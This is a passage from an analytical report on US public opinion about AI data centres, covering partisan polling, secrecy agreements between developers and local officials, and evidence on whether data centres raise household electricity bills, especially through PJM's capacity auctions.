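Pollsters also describe "nearby" differently, but the exact distance may not matter much. Politico asked in October about a data centre within three miles and found 50 per cent against. CNBC found 63 per cent of the electorate against one nearby, and its question to MAGA supporters specified ten miles. If respondents were paying close attention to distance, opposition would probably have been higher in the Politico poll.

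The larger difference is between views of a data centre nearby and views of data centres in general. Change Research has asked about both since March 2025, and also about property near the respondent's own home. These are its results for all voters, with support first and opposition second.

| Where to build | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | 36% / 53% |
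| In your local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25–26% / 65% |
| Near your home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

(The ranges appear because Change Research tried two wordings in April, one that mentioned AI and one that described data centres only as places that store and process data. Mentioning AI lowered national support by just two points.)

Republicans and Democrats differ most on whether to build data centres nationally. In April, 47 to 52 per cent of Republican voters supported building them across the country, compared with only 23 to 24 per cent of Democrats. Yet a small majority of the same Republican voters opposed one locally. Some of them probably want the country to have data centres, but in other towns. Most Democrats don't want them nationally or locally.

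YouGov's polls for *The Economist* had similar results. Between 29 May and 1 June, YouGov asked whether new data centres were good or bad for the country. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, "bad" led "good" by 46 points, compared with only 10 among Trump voters, according to The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026). YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reported that by the end of August, 51 per cent of all adults said "bad" and 20 per cent "good", while nearly two-thirds opposed a new data centre in their own community.

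In June, *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) reported that a plurality of Americans, but not a majority, thought the US should stop building data centres. Rasmussen Reports found in July that most voters opposed a data centre near them but also did not want Congress to get involved. MAGA supporters seem particularly reluctant to stop the technology itself. In CNBC's October poll, nearly 55 per cent of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27 per cent preferred a pause. That question was about AI development, not data centres, so it does not measure support for a moratorium on building them.

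Support also shifts with what voters are told about a data centre. Climate Power's *NEW POLLING* found that supporters outnumbered opponents by 25 points if a data centre ran on clean energy, but opponents led by 16 points if it ran on fossil fuels. When the Rainey Center, a policy group, told voters that modern data centres recycle their water, net support rose by 31 points. Both results call for caution. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and the Rainey Center's respondents heard a reassuring statement about water without the objections from neighbours or rival experts that they would hear at a public hearing.

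The parties are closer on who should pay. The Rainey Center found that 61 per cent of voters wanted Congress to turn technology companies' voluntary pledge to build or supply their own electricity into binding law, while only 15 per cent thought the voluntary version was enough. Two-thirds wanted developers to sign a community benefits agreement before construction began. Neither result is broken down by party, but Yale's climate researchers published a breakdown for a related idea. It would make new data centres offset their electricity use by insulating local homes and putting solar panels on them. Seventy-four per cent of voters supported it, ranging from 88 per cent of liberal Democrats to 63 per cent of conservative Republicans.

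The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000 per resident, though 22 per cent wanted more than $1 million. People can name any price in a survey, and a developer might well reach a deal with them for less. Still, the answers suggest that much of the opposition is open to negotiation.

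### The Yale result on conservative Republicans

Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Change in the American Mind*, surveyed 930 registered voters on 17–26 April for Yale and George Mason universities. They asked about building data centres, described as large computing facilities for AI, in respondents' local areas. 58 per cent were opposed, 15 per cent were in favour and most of the rest took neither side. The survey also covered climate policy, so the same respondents' views on data centres can be compared with their views on a subject that normally divides the parties.

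| Percentage who... | Liberal Democrats | Moderate or conservative Democrats | Liberal or moderate Republicans | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose a local data centre | 74 | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Support local community solar power | 76 | 61 | 48 | 32 |
| Support a fully clean-energy economy by 2050 | 93 | 86 | 55 | 31 |
| Think global warming should be a high priority | 84 | 70 | 36 | 11 |

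Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans are 21 points apart on data centres, 62 on clean energy and 73 on the priority of global warming. Community solar is the fairest comparison, because that question was also about local building and had a neutral option. The gap there is 44 points, about twice the gap on data centres.

On the three climate questions, the figures in the table fall with each step to the right. On data centres, the figure rises at the last step, with conservative Republicans more opposed than moderate ones and almost level with moderate Democrats. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's climate communication programme, told Grist in an article that Spotlight PA republished that he was not sure he had ever seen a chart like it. The result fits the idea that the left and right are converging on this issue.

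However, the survey included only 274 conservative Republicans, with a margin of error of 6 points, and 123 liberal or moderate ones, with a margin of 9. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups is about 11 points (the square root of the sum of the squared margins). The observed difference was 9 points, so chance could have produced it.

The figures for support weaken the result further. Conservative Republicans were more likely than moderate ones to oppose a local data centre, but they were also more likely to support one (22 per cent compared with 15). Opposition exceeded support by 31 points among conservatives and 29 among moderates, which is practically the same. The main difference was that more moderates had no view, with 42 per cent neither supporting nor opposing a data centre. The Yale result is better described as showing that conservative Republicans were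 more likely to have a view, whether for or against.

Other surveys do not find the pattern either. In an earlier report for the Pew Research Center, Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues asked about the effects of data centres on the environment, energy bills and other matters, and found little difference between conservative and moderate Republicans. In February, Climate Power (2026) found that 50 per cent of conservatives and 50 per cent of moderates were against building AI data centres close to where people live, with liberals at 58 per cent. CNBC's October figures lean slightly the other way, because MAGA supporters were a little more willing than Republicans in general to have one nearby. (MAGA supporters and conservatives overlap but are not the same people.)

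The recurring division is between liberal Democrats and moderate or conservative ones. In Pew's survey, 66 per cent of liberal Democrats said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 38 per cent of moderate and conservative Democrats. In Yale's, the two groups were 17 points apart on having a data centre locally, a wider gap than between the two groups of Republicans.

### Is the gap getting wider?

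Opinion has quickly turned against data centres. The Change Research figures show that in March 2025 most voters supported data centres nationally and half supported one in their own area. Early that year, most had heard little or nothing about any being built near them. In January 2026, only 28 per cent told Politico that they opposed one within three miles, and E&E News' *The tech industry’s political maze on AI data centers* described most voters as indifferent or mildly positive. By October, opposition had reached 50 per cent, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). Annenberg recorded a 12-point rise in opposition between the spring and the summer, while views of AI itself hardly changed. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reported a similar shift for Pew between January and September, but many people were still unsure or unfamiliar with the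 subject.

Wisconsin has the clearest record by party, because the Marquette Law School poll there has repeatedly asked whether the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits. In October 2025, 55 per cent of 846 registered voters said they did, with little difference between parties. The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025) reported the share as 56 per cent among Democrats, 55 among independents and 53 among Republicans.

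The parties' near-agreement lasted about four months. In February 2026 the total was 70 per cent, and Marquette Law School (2026) put Democrats at 85 per cent and Republicans at 55. The gap had grown from 3 points to 30, almost entirely because Democrats had changed their minds. The poll's director, Charles Franklin, had warned in October that the parties might separate on a new issue like this, and told Marquette Wire, a student news outlet, "I now rest my case." By August the total was 78 per cent. The Center Square reported that opposition had grown again since July among Democrats and independents but fallen slightly among Republicans.

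Wisconsin looks less divided when voters are asked a different question. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Backlash Upends Swing State Governor's Race* describes a League of American Workers poll that asked whether voters had a favourable view of data centres. Fifty-eight per cent of Republicans and 70 per cent of Democrats had an unfavourable view, a gap of 12 points. Marquette's question leaves little room for an undecided answer and asks people to judge the overall trade-off, which may bring party loyalties into their answers.

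In Change Research's national surveys, support for building data centres across the country also fell among Republican voters between December and April, from 56 per cent to about 50. Among Democrats it fell from 33 per cent to about 24. That is a slightly wider gap, but nothing like Wisconsin's. Long and Blaeser found opposition growing in both parties by July, and much faster among Democrats. The national gap has probably widened since late 2025, mainly because Democrats turned against data centres sooner and further. Republicans show no sign yet of rallying to defend them.

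President Trump may be part of the reason. In February *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reported that opinions of a project swung when Politico's pollsters associated it with Trump. Voters have also begun to link the issue to the parties. By October nearly half of Americans named Republicans as the party keenest to build data centres, up from 38 per cent in January, and 44 per cent named Democrats as the party that would stop local development. If these associations influence people's views, some Republicans could move back towards support. But Democratic opposition is already around 80 per cent in CNBC's poll and can't rise much further, so the gap would narrow if more Republicans came to oppose data centres.

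### How much voters care

The parties differ more in how strongly they object than in whether they do. In Gallup's poll, 56 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans were strongly opposed, a gap of 17 points, compared with 12 points for opposition of any kind. Among opponents, about three-quarters of Democrats and about six in ten Republicans felt strongly.

People can feel strongly about a nearby data centre without basing their vote on it. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that, in a July poll of 1,100 likely voters, 27 per cent named the economy as their most important issue, 16 per cent immigration and 13 per cent healthcare. Some of those who chose the economy may have had data centres in mind, since people who fear higher electricity bills could reasonably call that an economic issue.

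When Politico asked more directly in October, 47 per cent of people said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data centre, and 36 per cent said the same of a Republican. If the candidate supported one, 41 per cent would be less likely to back a Republican and 39 per cent a Democrat. Answers like these tend to exaggerate the effect, because a loyal Democrat who says an issue makes her more likely to vote Democratic was going to do so anyway. Many voters also lacked the information to act on their view. Less than two weeks before the midterms, 46 per cent did not know where their own House candidate stood on data centres.

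## Why does secrecy anger people on both sides?

Some opponents of data centres did not object to them at first. Max Moran, of Mason County, Kentucky, told county officials in July 2025 that he had initially liked the idea of one but had grown wary. He said some of his neighbours did not mind a data centre but were "against how secretive it's been", according to The Ledger Independent, a local newspaper. People can object to secrecy whatever they think of AI, climate change or President Trump, which is probably why the complaint comes up in so many places. Secrecy also makes the other complaints harder to settle, because nobody can check a promise about water or power without the figures.

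### How developers keep a project quiet

Companies usually keep a project secret by signing an NDA with the officials who will handle it. Uphaus, in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*, quotes one that Amazon signed with Stafford County, Virginia, in 2018. It covers any non-public information about Amazon that the company marks as confidential or that officials should reasonably treat as such. These agreements often hide a project's size and its demand for power and water, and sometimes the company's name. Officials may sign without much thought. North Mankato, Minnesota, agreed to an NDA five minutes after a developer emailed to ask for one, according to Government Technology.

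Developers also use code names and shell companies, which conceal who is behind a project. In Becker, Minnesota, Google's plan was called "Project Pine" and its lawyers represented a company called Jet Stream. Public Record Media found that a county attorney was working with those lawyers on a timetable for the project's tax break before the public knew about it. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. For most of the proposals, officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what looked like shell companies.

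Buying land through a proxy, or taking out private options on it, also keeps information from the neighbours, who may know only that somebody is offering a lot of money. Moran had heard of offers as high as $60,000 an acre in Mason County.

Water and power figures can stay secret even after a public body has agreed to supply a site. In September 2025 the Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements for land that Google had bought in Botetourt County. When The Roanoke Rambler, a local news outlet, asked for the contracts, the authority blacked out the amount of water, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). The authority released the figures after months of dispute and thousands of dollars in legal bills, the Virginia Coalition for Open Government noted.

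### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

According to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*, Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the university, and Viktor Newby, a student there, sent freedom-of-information requests to every Virginia locality with a proposed or existing data centre. Of 31 localities, 25 (81 per cent) had at least one non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with a data-centre company. Bonds and Newby published the result in the Virginia Mercury, a news site, on 30 April 2025. It is the source for The Next Web's *Data centre backlash goes national as protests hit 42 US states*, which reports that roughly 80 per cent of Virginia localities "weighing data centre proposals" were under NDAs.

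Bonds and Newby counted localities rather than projects, so a county with ten projects and one NDA counts once, the same as a county with one project and one NDA. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), a report from the NPR network, wrongly says that 25 of 31 projects had NDAs. The Next Web's wording is also slightly inaccurate, because some of the localities already had data centres and may not have been considering new ones.

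Some of the agreements may also be old. Uphaus reported that, earlier in the research, the city of Fredericksburg produced one NDA, which it had signed with Amazon in 2018 for a project that apparently never happened. Some of Amazon's other NDAs may have been for warehouses. The finding is good evidence that NDAs are normal in Virginia, but it doesn't show what share of current proposals are under one. In Wisconsin, four of the seven projects counted were under NDAs, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

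### Mason County, Kentucky

Mason County, on the Ohio River, is largely rural and strongly Republican. *Meta to build data center outside Maysville, Kentucky* (Swartsell, October 2026) reported that Meta's project had been in the works for almost two years, so talks probably began in late 2024.

On 15 July 2025 Moran asked the members of the fiscal court, the county's elected governing body, whether they had signed NDAs. Owen McNeill, who leads the court as judge-executive, said he was bound by 12 to 14, not all of them about data centres, because he was talking to companies in several industries. Two commissioners had signed and a third had not. The county attorney, John Estill, told Moran that he could comment but not question the court. When Moran asked how many people the project would displace, nobody answered.

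In August a resident, Jennifer Setty-Botkin, requested all the county's records on the data centre, including environmental studies and discussions of tax incentives. Officials agreed to provide meeting minutes but withheld everything else, saying the company had insisted on an NDA before it would consider the county. The state attorney general's office upheld the refusal on 19 September in *25-ORD-265* (2025), because state law exempts records about where a business might locate until someone has publicly disclosed its interest in coming to Kentucky. The exemption generally does not cover permit applications, but the company had not yet made any. Since the decision rested on the statute, the county could have kept the same records secret without an NDA.

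Officials had told the attorney general's office that an application for a zoning change "would certainly require disclosure". Yet on 22 May 2026 Mason County gave final approval to rezone 28 properties while the company was still anonymous (Snyder, 2026, *Mason County gives final approval on rezoning properties for data center construction*). A residents' group, We Are Mason County, had sued over the zoning plan two months earlier. The county's rules included some protections, such as a 750-foot distance from homes and a 50-decibel noise limit (WEKU, 2026), but residents had to judge the company's promises without knowing its record elsewhere.

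Mason County residents learned in mid-October that Meta was behind the data center, fifteen months after Moran asked his questions. Tate (2026) reported in *Meta is behind Mason County data center project* that the fiscal court approved three agreements for the campus that same week. The company will get a 40-year local tax break, according to Niemeyer (2026) in *Meta revealed as company behind controversial Mason County hyperscale data center*.

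### Pima County, Arizona

Pima County, which includes Tucson, usually votes Democratic. In 2023 its procurement director signed a non-disclosure agreement that named Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, as the company behind "Project Blue". The agreement required the county to keep the company's name secret for five years or until the project was finished, whichever came first, according to Arizona Luminaria (2025), a local news site. County officials signed another agreement in June 2024 with the "business prospect" representing the project, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

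Some elected officials knew less than their own staff. In June 2025 Pima County's supervisors approved the sale of 290 acres of desert for Project Blue without complete information, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Secrecy around Project Blue prompts calls for NDA limits*. The county's announcement, *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider*, quoted a business leader who called the $3.6 billion project the largest in southern Arizona's history, and included the county administrator's assurance that the agreement protected water supplies. Officials later named the developer, Beale Infrastructure, but not the company that would use the site.

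That summer the administrator, Jan Lesher, gave Arizona Luminaria a 2023 memo that revealed the company was Amazon. The county said releasing it was a mistake, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Rocque Perez, a Tucson city council member who had not signed an NDA, told Arizona Luminaria that not knowing the user had limited what he "could confidently consider and comment on".

The developer wanted the city to annex the site so that the city would serve it, but in August the council voted unanimously against annexation. The developer and the local electric utility continued the project outside the city limits and asked state regulators to approve a power supply. Amazon later said it had no commitments or agreements to develop the project, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center rebellion is here, and it's reshaping the political landscape*. People in Tucson had also objected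 to the project's use of water and power, so it is hard to say how much the secrecy contributed to the vote.

The county changed its rules on 3 September 2025. NDAs now initially last 180 days, and staff must give supervisors a confidential report on each project, including who will use it. The NDA expires and full disclosure begins 90 days before any public body decides, Arizona Luminaria reported. Under those rules, both the supervisors and the public would have known about Amazon before the supervisors voted on the land.

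### Do developers need the secrecy?

Developers and officials have several reasons for secrecy, some of them good. For each reason, the table shows who would need to be kept from knowing and roughly when the reason stops applying.

| Reason | Who must not know | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Landowners would raise their prices | Owners whose land the developer still wants | When the options are signed |
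| Rivals would learn the company's plans | Other technology companies and developers | When building starts, though some technical designs may need longer |
| The project may never go ahead | The general public | When the company seeks rezoning or a tax break |
| Officials might break share-trading law | Investors | When the company announces the project |
| Residents might drive the project away | Residents | When the project has its approvals |

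The argument about land prices makes sense when a developer buys from private owners, though the secrecy loses those owners money. It is much weaker in Pima County, where the public was the seller. A county selling land has good reason to want its supervisors to know that one of the world's richest companies may be behind the purchase.

Companies do have trade secrets, but a data centre's total water and power use probably isn't one. Kenny Havard, the president of West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana, refused to sign NDAs for a $10 billion data centre. Michigan Public reported that the parish posted the water and power agreements, land appraisals and full deal on its website, and that the data centre is under construction. Rivals can also estimate a site's capacity from satellite pictures, as Epoch AI does.

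David Cuillier, who studies freedom of information at the University of Florida, told the network that secrecy also gives developers a bargaining advantage as they go from parish to parish looking for the best deal. Local governments that could see one another's offers might offer less.

Estill's defence in Mason County was that "a conversation about a project is not a project". This is reasonable for the first few months. Some inquiries come to nothing, as the abandoned Amazon project in Fredericksburg did, and announcing every one would alarm people needlessly. But the defence no longer holds once a county is rezoning 28 properties, because the project is then well past conversation.

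Wes Cummins, chief executive of the developer Applied Digital, told Michigan Public that NDAs keep officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules, because his company is publicly traded and news of a large project can move its share price. One campus probably matters more to the share price of a company like his than to Meta's. But the company can remove the insider-trading risk at any time by announcing the project. In Boyce, Louisiana, officials signed NDAs for Applied Digital's "Project Lightning" starting in December 2024. A local board approved the $3.6 billion deal on 23 April 2026, at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. An announcement in March would presumably have satisfied the same law and let residents speak before the vote. Cummins said he would love to drop NDAs because they feel "sneaky to people".

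Some officials argue that NDAs get them more information. Susan Bourgeois, a Louisiana official, said companies were more forthcoming once they had an NDA. That may well be true for the officials who sign, but in Pima County the information did not get beyond them.

Others say signing NDAs is routine. The city manager of Sand Springs, Oklahoma, pointed out that his city had signed them with companies such as the restaurant chain Olive Garden. Bonds accepted that NDAs are common in economic development, but told Uphaus they are a much greater concern when a project could use as much energy as a whole county.

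The last reason in the table is the hardest to defend in public, though McNeill came close to giving it in July 2025, when he said he knew of many projects that people "don't understand, get awfully nervous and run projects off". He thought communities lost jobs as a result, and he must sometimes be right. But this is the only one of the five reasons that requires keeping residents uninformed until the vote.

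### How the left and the right describe the wrong

Critics on the left tend to criticize the company first. Noël, in *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, a guide from the consumer group Public Citizen, accuses Big Tech of abusing nondisclosure agreements to hide projects until developers have their permits and subsidies. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Applauds Pima County AZ For Reining In Corrupt Secret Deals* (2025) calls the agreements "simply and comically corrupt". The anti-monopoly group objects that the public can't see how officials are using tax money and that elected officials don't understand what they are voting on.

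People on the right more often talk about being surprised by a project near their homes and let down by their officials. Amy Kremer of HumansFirst told reporters that people "just woke up one day" and found a "monstrosity" was coming to their community. In Coweta, Oklahoma, a sign at a petition drive read "NDAs BETRAY", and the petitioners wanted the city to fire an official who had signed one. The Commonwealth Policy Center, a socially conservative group in Kentucky, stressed the damage to public trust from officials signing NDAs in Boyd County.

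These are differences of emphasis, and a few quotations can't establish how millions of people think. In Sand Springs, where many of the opponents had voted for Trump three times, Kyle Schmidt asked what had happened to the politicians "who promised to protect us from these big corporations". Public Citizen could have made the same complaint. People can support publishing the plans before the vote whether they blame the company for demanding an NDA or the official for signing it.

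### Attempts to limit NDAs

Lawmakers from both parties have tried to restrict these nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), mostly without success. Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, found bills in more than a dozen states by 21 August, but only Delaware's had passed the legislature. Business groups had opposed the bills. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) bars state and local government from signing NDAs that hide information about data centres able to use 100 MW or more. Any such agreement would be "void and unenforceable", according to WBOC.

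The issue divided Republicans in Florida, who control both chambers of the legislature. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted to ban nondisclosure agreements, and the Senate was willing to pass the ban, but the House removed it from the bill. *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (Sexton, 2026) says that House members rewrote the bill after conversations with the White House. The law DeSantis signed in May allows cities and counties to sign nondisclosure agreements lasting up to 12 months (WUSF, 2026).

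In Pennsylvania, Spotlight PA (2026) used records requests to find at least eight data-centre NDAs signed by township, county and state officials. In August, Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, banned them for the agencies he oversees, but townships and counties can still sign them. A bipartisan Minnesota bill passed a House committee in March, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements*, but had not become law by the time of Miller's count. Wyoming's lawmakers quickly rejected a broader proposal, according to Brechner News' *Bills would prohibit secrecy in data center agreements*.

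Congress has not imposed any limit. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 43 federal bills on any aspect of data centres. None had become law by the end of July, while state legislatures had enacted 47 measures.

Banning NDAs might not achieve much by itself. Kentucky's records law protected Mason County's files regardless of the NDA. A state bill (Kentucky General Assembly, 2026) would stop agencies from promising more confidentiality than state law allows, but that rule alone would not have opened those files. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that officials in DeForest, Wisconsin, worked on a $12 billion project for months before announcing it, even though they had not signed an NDA.

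LeRoy (2026), in *Memo to New Governors and Legislators on Effective Data Center Reform*, proposes that states instead require local governments to publish full details of any large project 90 days before a final vote on land or incentives, and to hold at least three hearings in that time. The rule would cover all projects above a set size, for example 50 MW or $25 million, including warehouses and car plants. Developers could still hold the early, private talks they say they need.

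### Does telling people early reduce opposition?

The evidence is thin, but Moran's account suggests that secrecy turned some people in Mason County against a project they might have accepted. He contrasted the project with a gas pipeline whose company had held an open house and answered questions, though Estill replied that the pipeline had also begun with confidential talks. Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy in Boyce, accepted that data centres were coming and welcomed the jobs, but objected that information came after the decisions.

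West Feliciana comes closest to a test of whether disclosure reduces anger. Its residents could read the whole deal, and they still worried about water, power, noise and the tax incentives. They may be less angry than people in Boyce, where a crowd booed on hearing that an environmental study would stay private. But nobody seems to have measured the difference or compared similar projects with early and late disclosure.

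There are also reasons to expect that ending secrecy would reduce opposition only modestly. Gallup's question about local data centres did not mention secrecy, and most people were still opposed. LeRoy wants early disclosure partly because it would give communities time to organise, and some of them would use that time to stop the project. Even so, *To NDA Or Not To NDA Your Data Center Proposal?* (Innis, 2026) reported in May that some companies were having second thoughts about NDAs because of the backlash.

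## Do data centres raise other people's electricity bills?

Data centres already raise other people's electricity bills in parts of the country, although they probably lowered them for most of the past decade. National studies find that growing demand held rates down slightly up to 2024. Since June 2025, data centres have added billions of dollars to the cost of power from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. A new customer tends to lower the price of power for everyone else when the system has spare capacity and raise it when capacity is short.

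### How one customer changes everyone's bill

A household's bill pays for electricity, for keeping power stations ready for peak demand, and for the wires. A large new user can raise all three costs.

PJM uses capacity auctions to pay power stations to be available in a future year. It forecasts that year's highest demand, adds a reserve, and accepts offers from generators, cheapest first, until it has enough capacity. The last offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. So when data centres raise the forecast, PJM buys more capacity and also pays more for the capacity it would have bought anyway, including from plants that are decades old. Data centres can therefore affect bills out of proportion to the power they use.

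In wholesale electricity markets, grid operators generally run the cheapest generators first, so they meet extra demand with more expensive ones, which then set the price for that hour.

Construction can also raise bills. A data centre may need a substation, high-voltage lines or a power plant. If a utility builds them, its regulator usually lets it recover the money from customers over many years. Households pay part of that unless the rules assign the cost to the data centre.

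But much of what a utility spends is fixed. It has to maintain the poles and wires however much electricity flows through them, so selling more electricity spreads that cost over more units. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a utility that has $1 billion of fixed costs a year and charges every customer the same amount per kilowatt-hour (kWh) to cover them.

| Illustration | Fixed costs | Sales | Charge per kWh |
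|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1 billion | 10 billion kWh | 10 cents |
| It opens and brings $150 million of new costs | $1.15 billion | 12.5 billion kWh | 9.2 cents |
| It opens and brings $400 million of new costs | $1.4 billion | 12.5 billion kWh | 11.2 cents |
| The utility spends the $150 million, but it never opens | $1.15 billion | 10 billion kWh | 11.5 cents |

This data centre would draw about 285 MW on average, well below the largest sites. At 10 cents per kWh, it would pay the utility $250 million a year. Other customers gain if serving it adds less than that to the utility's costs, lose if it adds more, and lose most if the utility spends money to serve the data centre but it never opens.

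Large businesses usually pay less per kWh than households, and a discount lowers the break-even point. If this data centre paid 6 cents, it would contribute $150 million, and everyone else would have to cover any new costs above that.

### The capacity auctions in PJM

Capacity in PJM cost $2.2 billion for the year that ended in May 2025 and $14.7 billion for the year after. The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day in 2024–25, according to EUCI's *Facing Economic, Capacity and Regulatory Pressures, PJM Offers New Policies*. In the July 2026 auction it was $325, the most that federal regulators allowed. The two previous auctions had also ended at their caps, according to OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*, so the price would presumably have gone higher without the caps.

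Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much of each auction's cost comes from existing and forecast data centres. Two trade publications reported the estimates, RTO Insider for the 2024 auction and Utility Dive for the later ones.

| Auction | Year covered, from June | Total cost | Due to data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025–26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
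| July 2025 | 2026–27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| December 2025 | 2027–28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| July 2026 | 2028–29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Altogether, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 per cent, to data centres. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand can't raise it further and instead leaves the region short of capacity, so the falling share doesn't necessarily mean that data centres matter less.

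Much of this money is for data centres that do not exist yet. Of the $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for data centres that had not been built but could be running by the 2027–28 delivery year, Utility Dive reported. Customers are therefore paying for forecast demand that may not appear. RTO Insider warned that most of the connection requests utilities had received might never lead to a supply of power.

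In the autumn of 2026, utilities sharply lowered their forecasts of demand from large users. PJM had planned a special purchase of about 6,800 MW to make up for the capacity it failed to buy in July. After the forecasts fell, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, as Howland reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). If the new forecasts are right, July's auction committed customers to paying for capacity to meet some demand that will not exist in 2028. State ratepayer advocates and the market monitor then asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They warned that holding it as planned could cost consumers billions unnecessarily, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026).

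### What that means for a household

The auction totals overstate the effect on bills. PJM (2026) points out that capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are only part of a retail bill. Some buyers also have their own plants or long-term contracts, which shield them from the auction price.

Utility Dive (2026) reported a better guide, the monitor's estimate that data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour (about one cent per kWh) to PJM's wholesale price between January and July 2026. This was 9 per cent of the total price. A household with average US consumption would pay roughly $110 more a year if its supplier passed on the full amount. The true cost may be higher, because the estimate covers only capacity, and data centres also affect the price of electricity and the cost of transmission lines.

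Even so, they can't account for all of the rise in PJM's total wholesale cost, which went up by 46 per cent over the same months, from $79.57 to $116.53 per megawatt-hour, while average demand rose by only 2.2 per cent. Even if the previous year's price had included none of the $10.48, that amount would account for only 28 per cent of the increase.

Some critics blame PJM more than the data centres. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros argue in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (2026) that PJM's auction design is the main reason power bills in the region have risen by about 20 per cent. They estimate that errors in PJM's model of the grid cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on AI data centres and the grid, so it has a commercial interest in the issue. But New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*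 (2026) quotes PJM itself admitting in May that its current market design is incompatible with securing enough capacity, partly because each auction fixes the price for only one year. A company deciding whether to build a power station needs to know roughly what it will earn over a much longer period.

This is compatible with the monitor's view. A badly designed market can make growth in demand more expensive than necessary, and the same flaws would have cost much less if demand had stayed flat. A legislator choosing between a moratorium and market reform should care whether demand or market design is to blame, even if someone paying the bill may not.

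High prices are supposed to attract new power stations, but so far few have been added. In July's auction, the price was about 11 times the 2024–25 level, yet new and upgraded generation made up just 525 MW of the total of more than 138,000 MW. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the previous auction's shortfall to a surge in data-centre demand combined with supply-chain problems.

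### Why national studies found the opposite

Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) examined state electricity prices in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, a study for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose where demand shrank, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. The study covered all growth in demand, including from factories. It also doesn't establish that growing demand lowered prices, because developers may choose states where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap.

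Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to avoid that problem. Two of them work for EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from utilities. They needed something that influenced where data centres were built but did not otherwise affect electricity prices, and they chose the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state. Companies later laid fibre-optic cable, which data centres need, along those highways. The plan should affect today's power prices only through data centres, population and economic activity, and the study controls for the last two.

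Every 10 per cent increase in a state's data-centre capacity is estimated to have lowered residential rates by about 0.4 per cent. On that basis, growth from 2019 to 2024 reduced the average household's rates by about 6 per cent.

This is probably the best evidence that data centres have lowered bills, but the 6 per cent looks high. Data centres more than doubled their electricity use in the five years to 2024, but still used less than 5 per cent of the US total that year. Adding two or three per cent to sales can't cut average costs by 6 per cent just by spreading fixed costs, even if serving the new customers adds no costs. Watten and colleagues also argue that new demand leads companies to build cheaper plants than the old ones, which could explain some of the difference. If it doesn't, the estimate is too large. The link between highways and data centres is also statistically rather weak,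 although a test designed for weak links still rejected the idea that data centres had raised prices.

Simpler comparisons support the same conclusion. Virginia has the most data centres, which use more than a fifth of its electricity, but its rates rose at close to the average pace. California's average price rose by nearly 40 per cent, largely because of wildfire costs, although the state had little data-centre growth.

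However, both studies' data end in 2024, so neither could have detected the impact of the first of PJM's expensive auctions, which took effect in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that the effect they found could reverse if the grid cannot add capacity affordably. In a summary of their study, they list turbine backlogs, transformer shortages, tariffs on solar equipment and slow permits as possible obstacles. The subtitle of Wiser's presentation *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (2025) begins "It could go either way". In PJM, the effect has since reversed, as Watten and colleagues warned it could.

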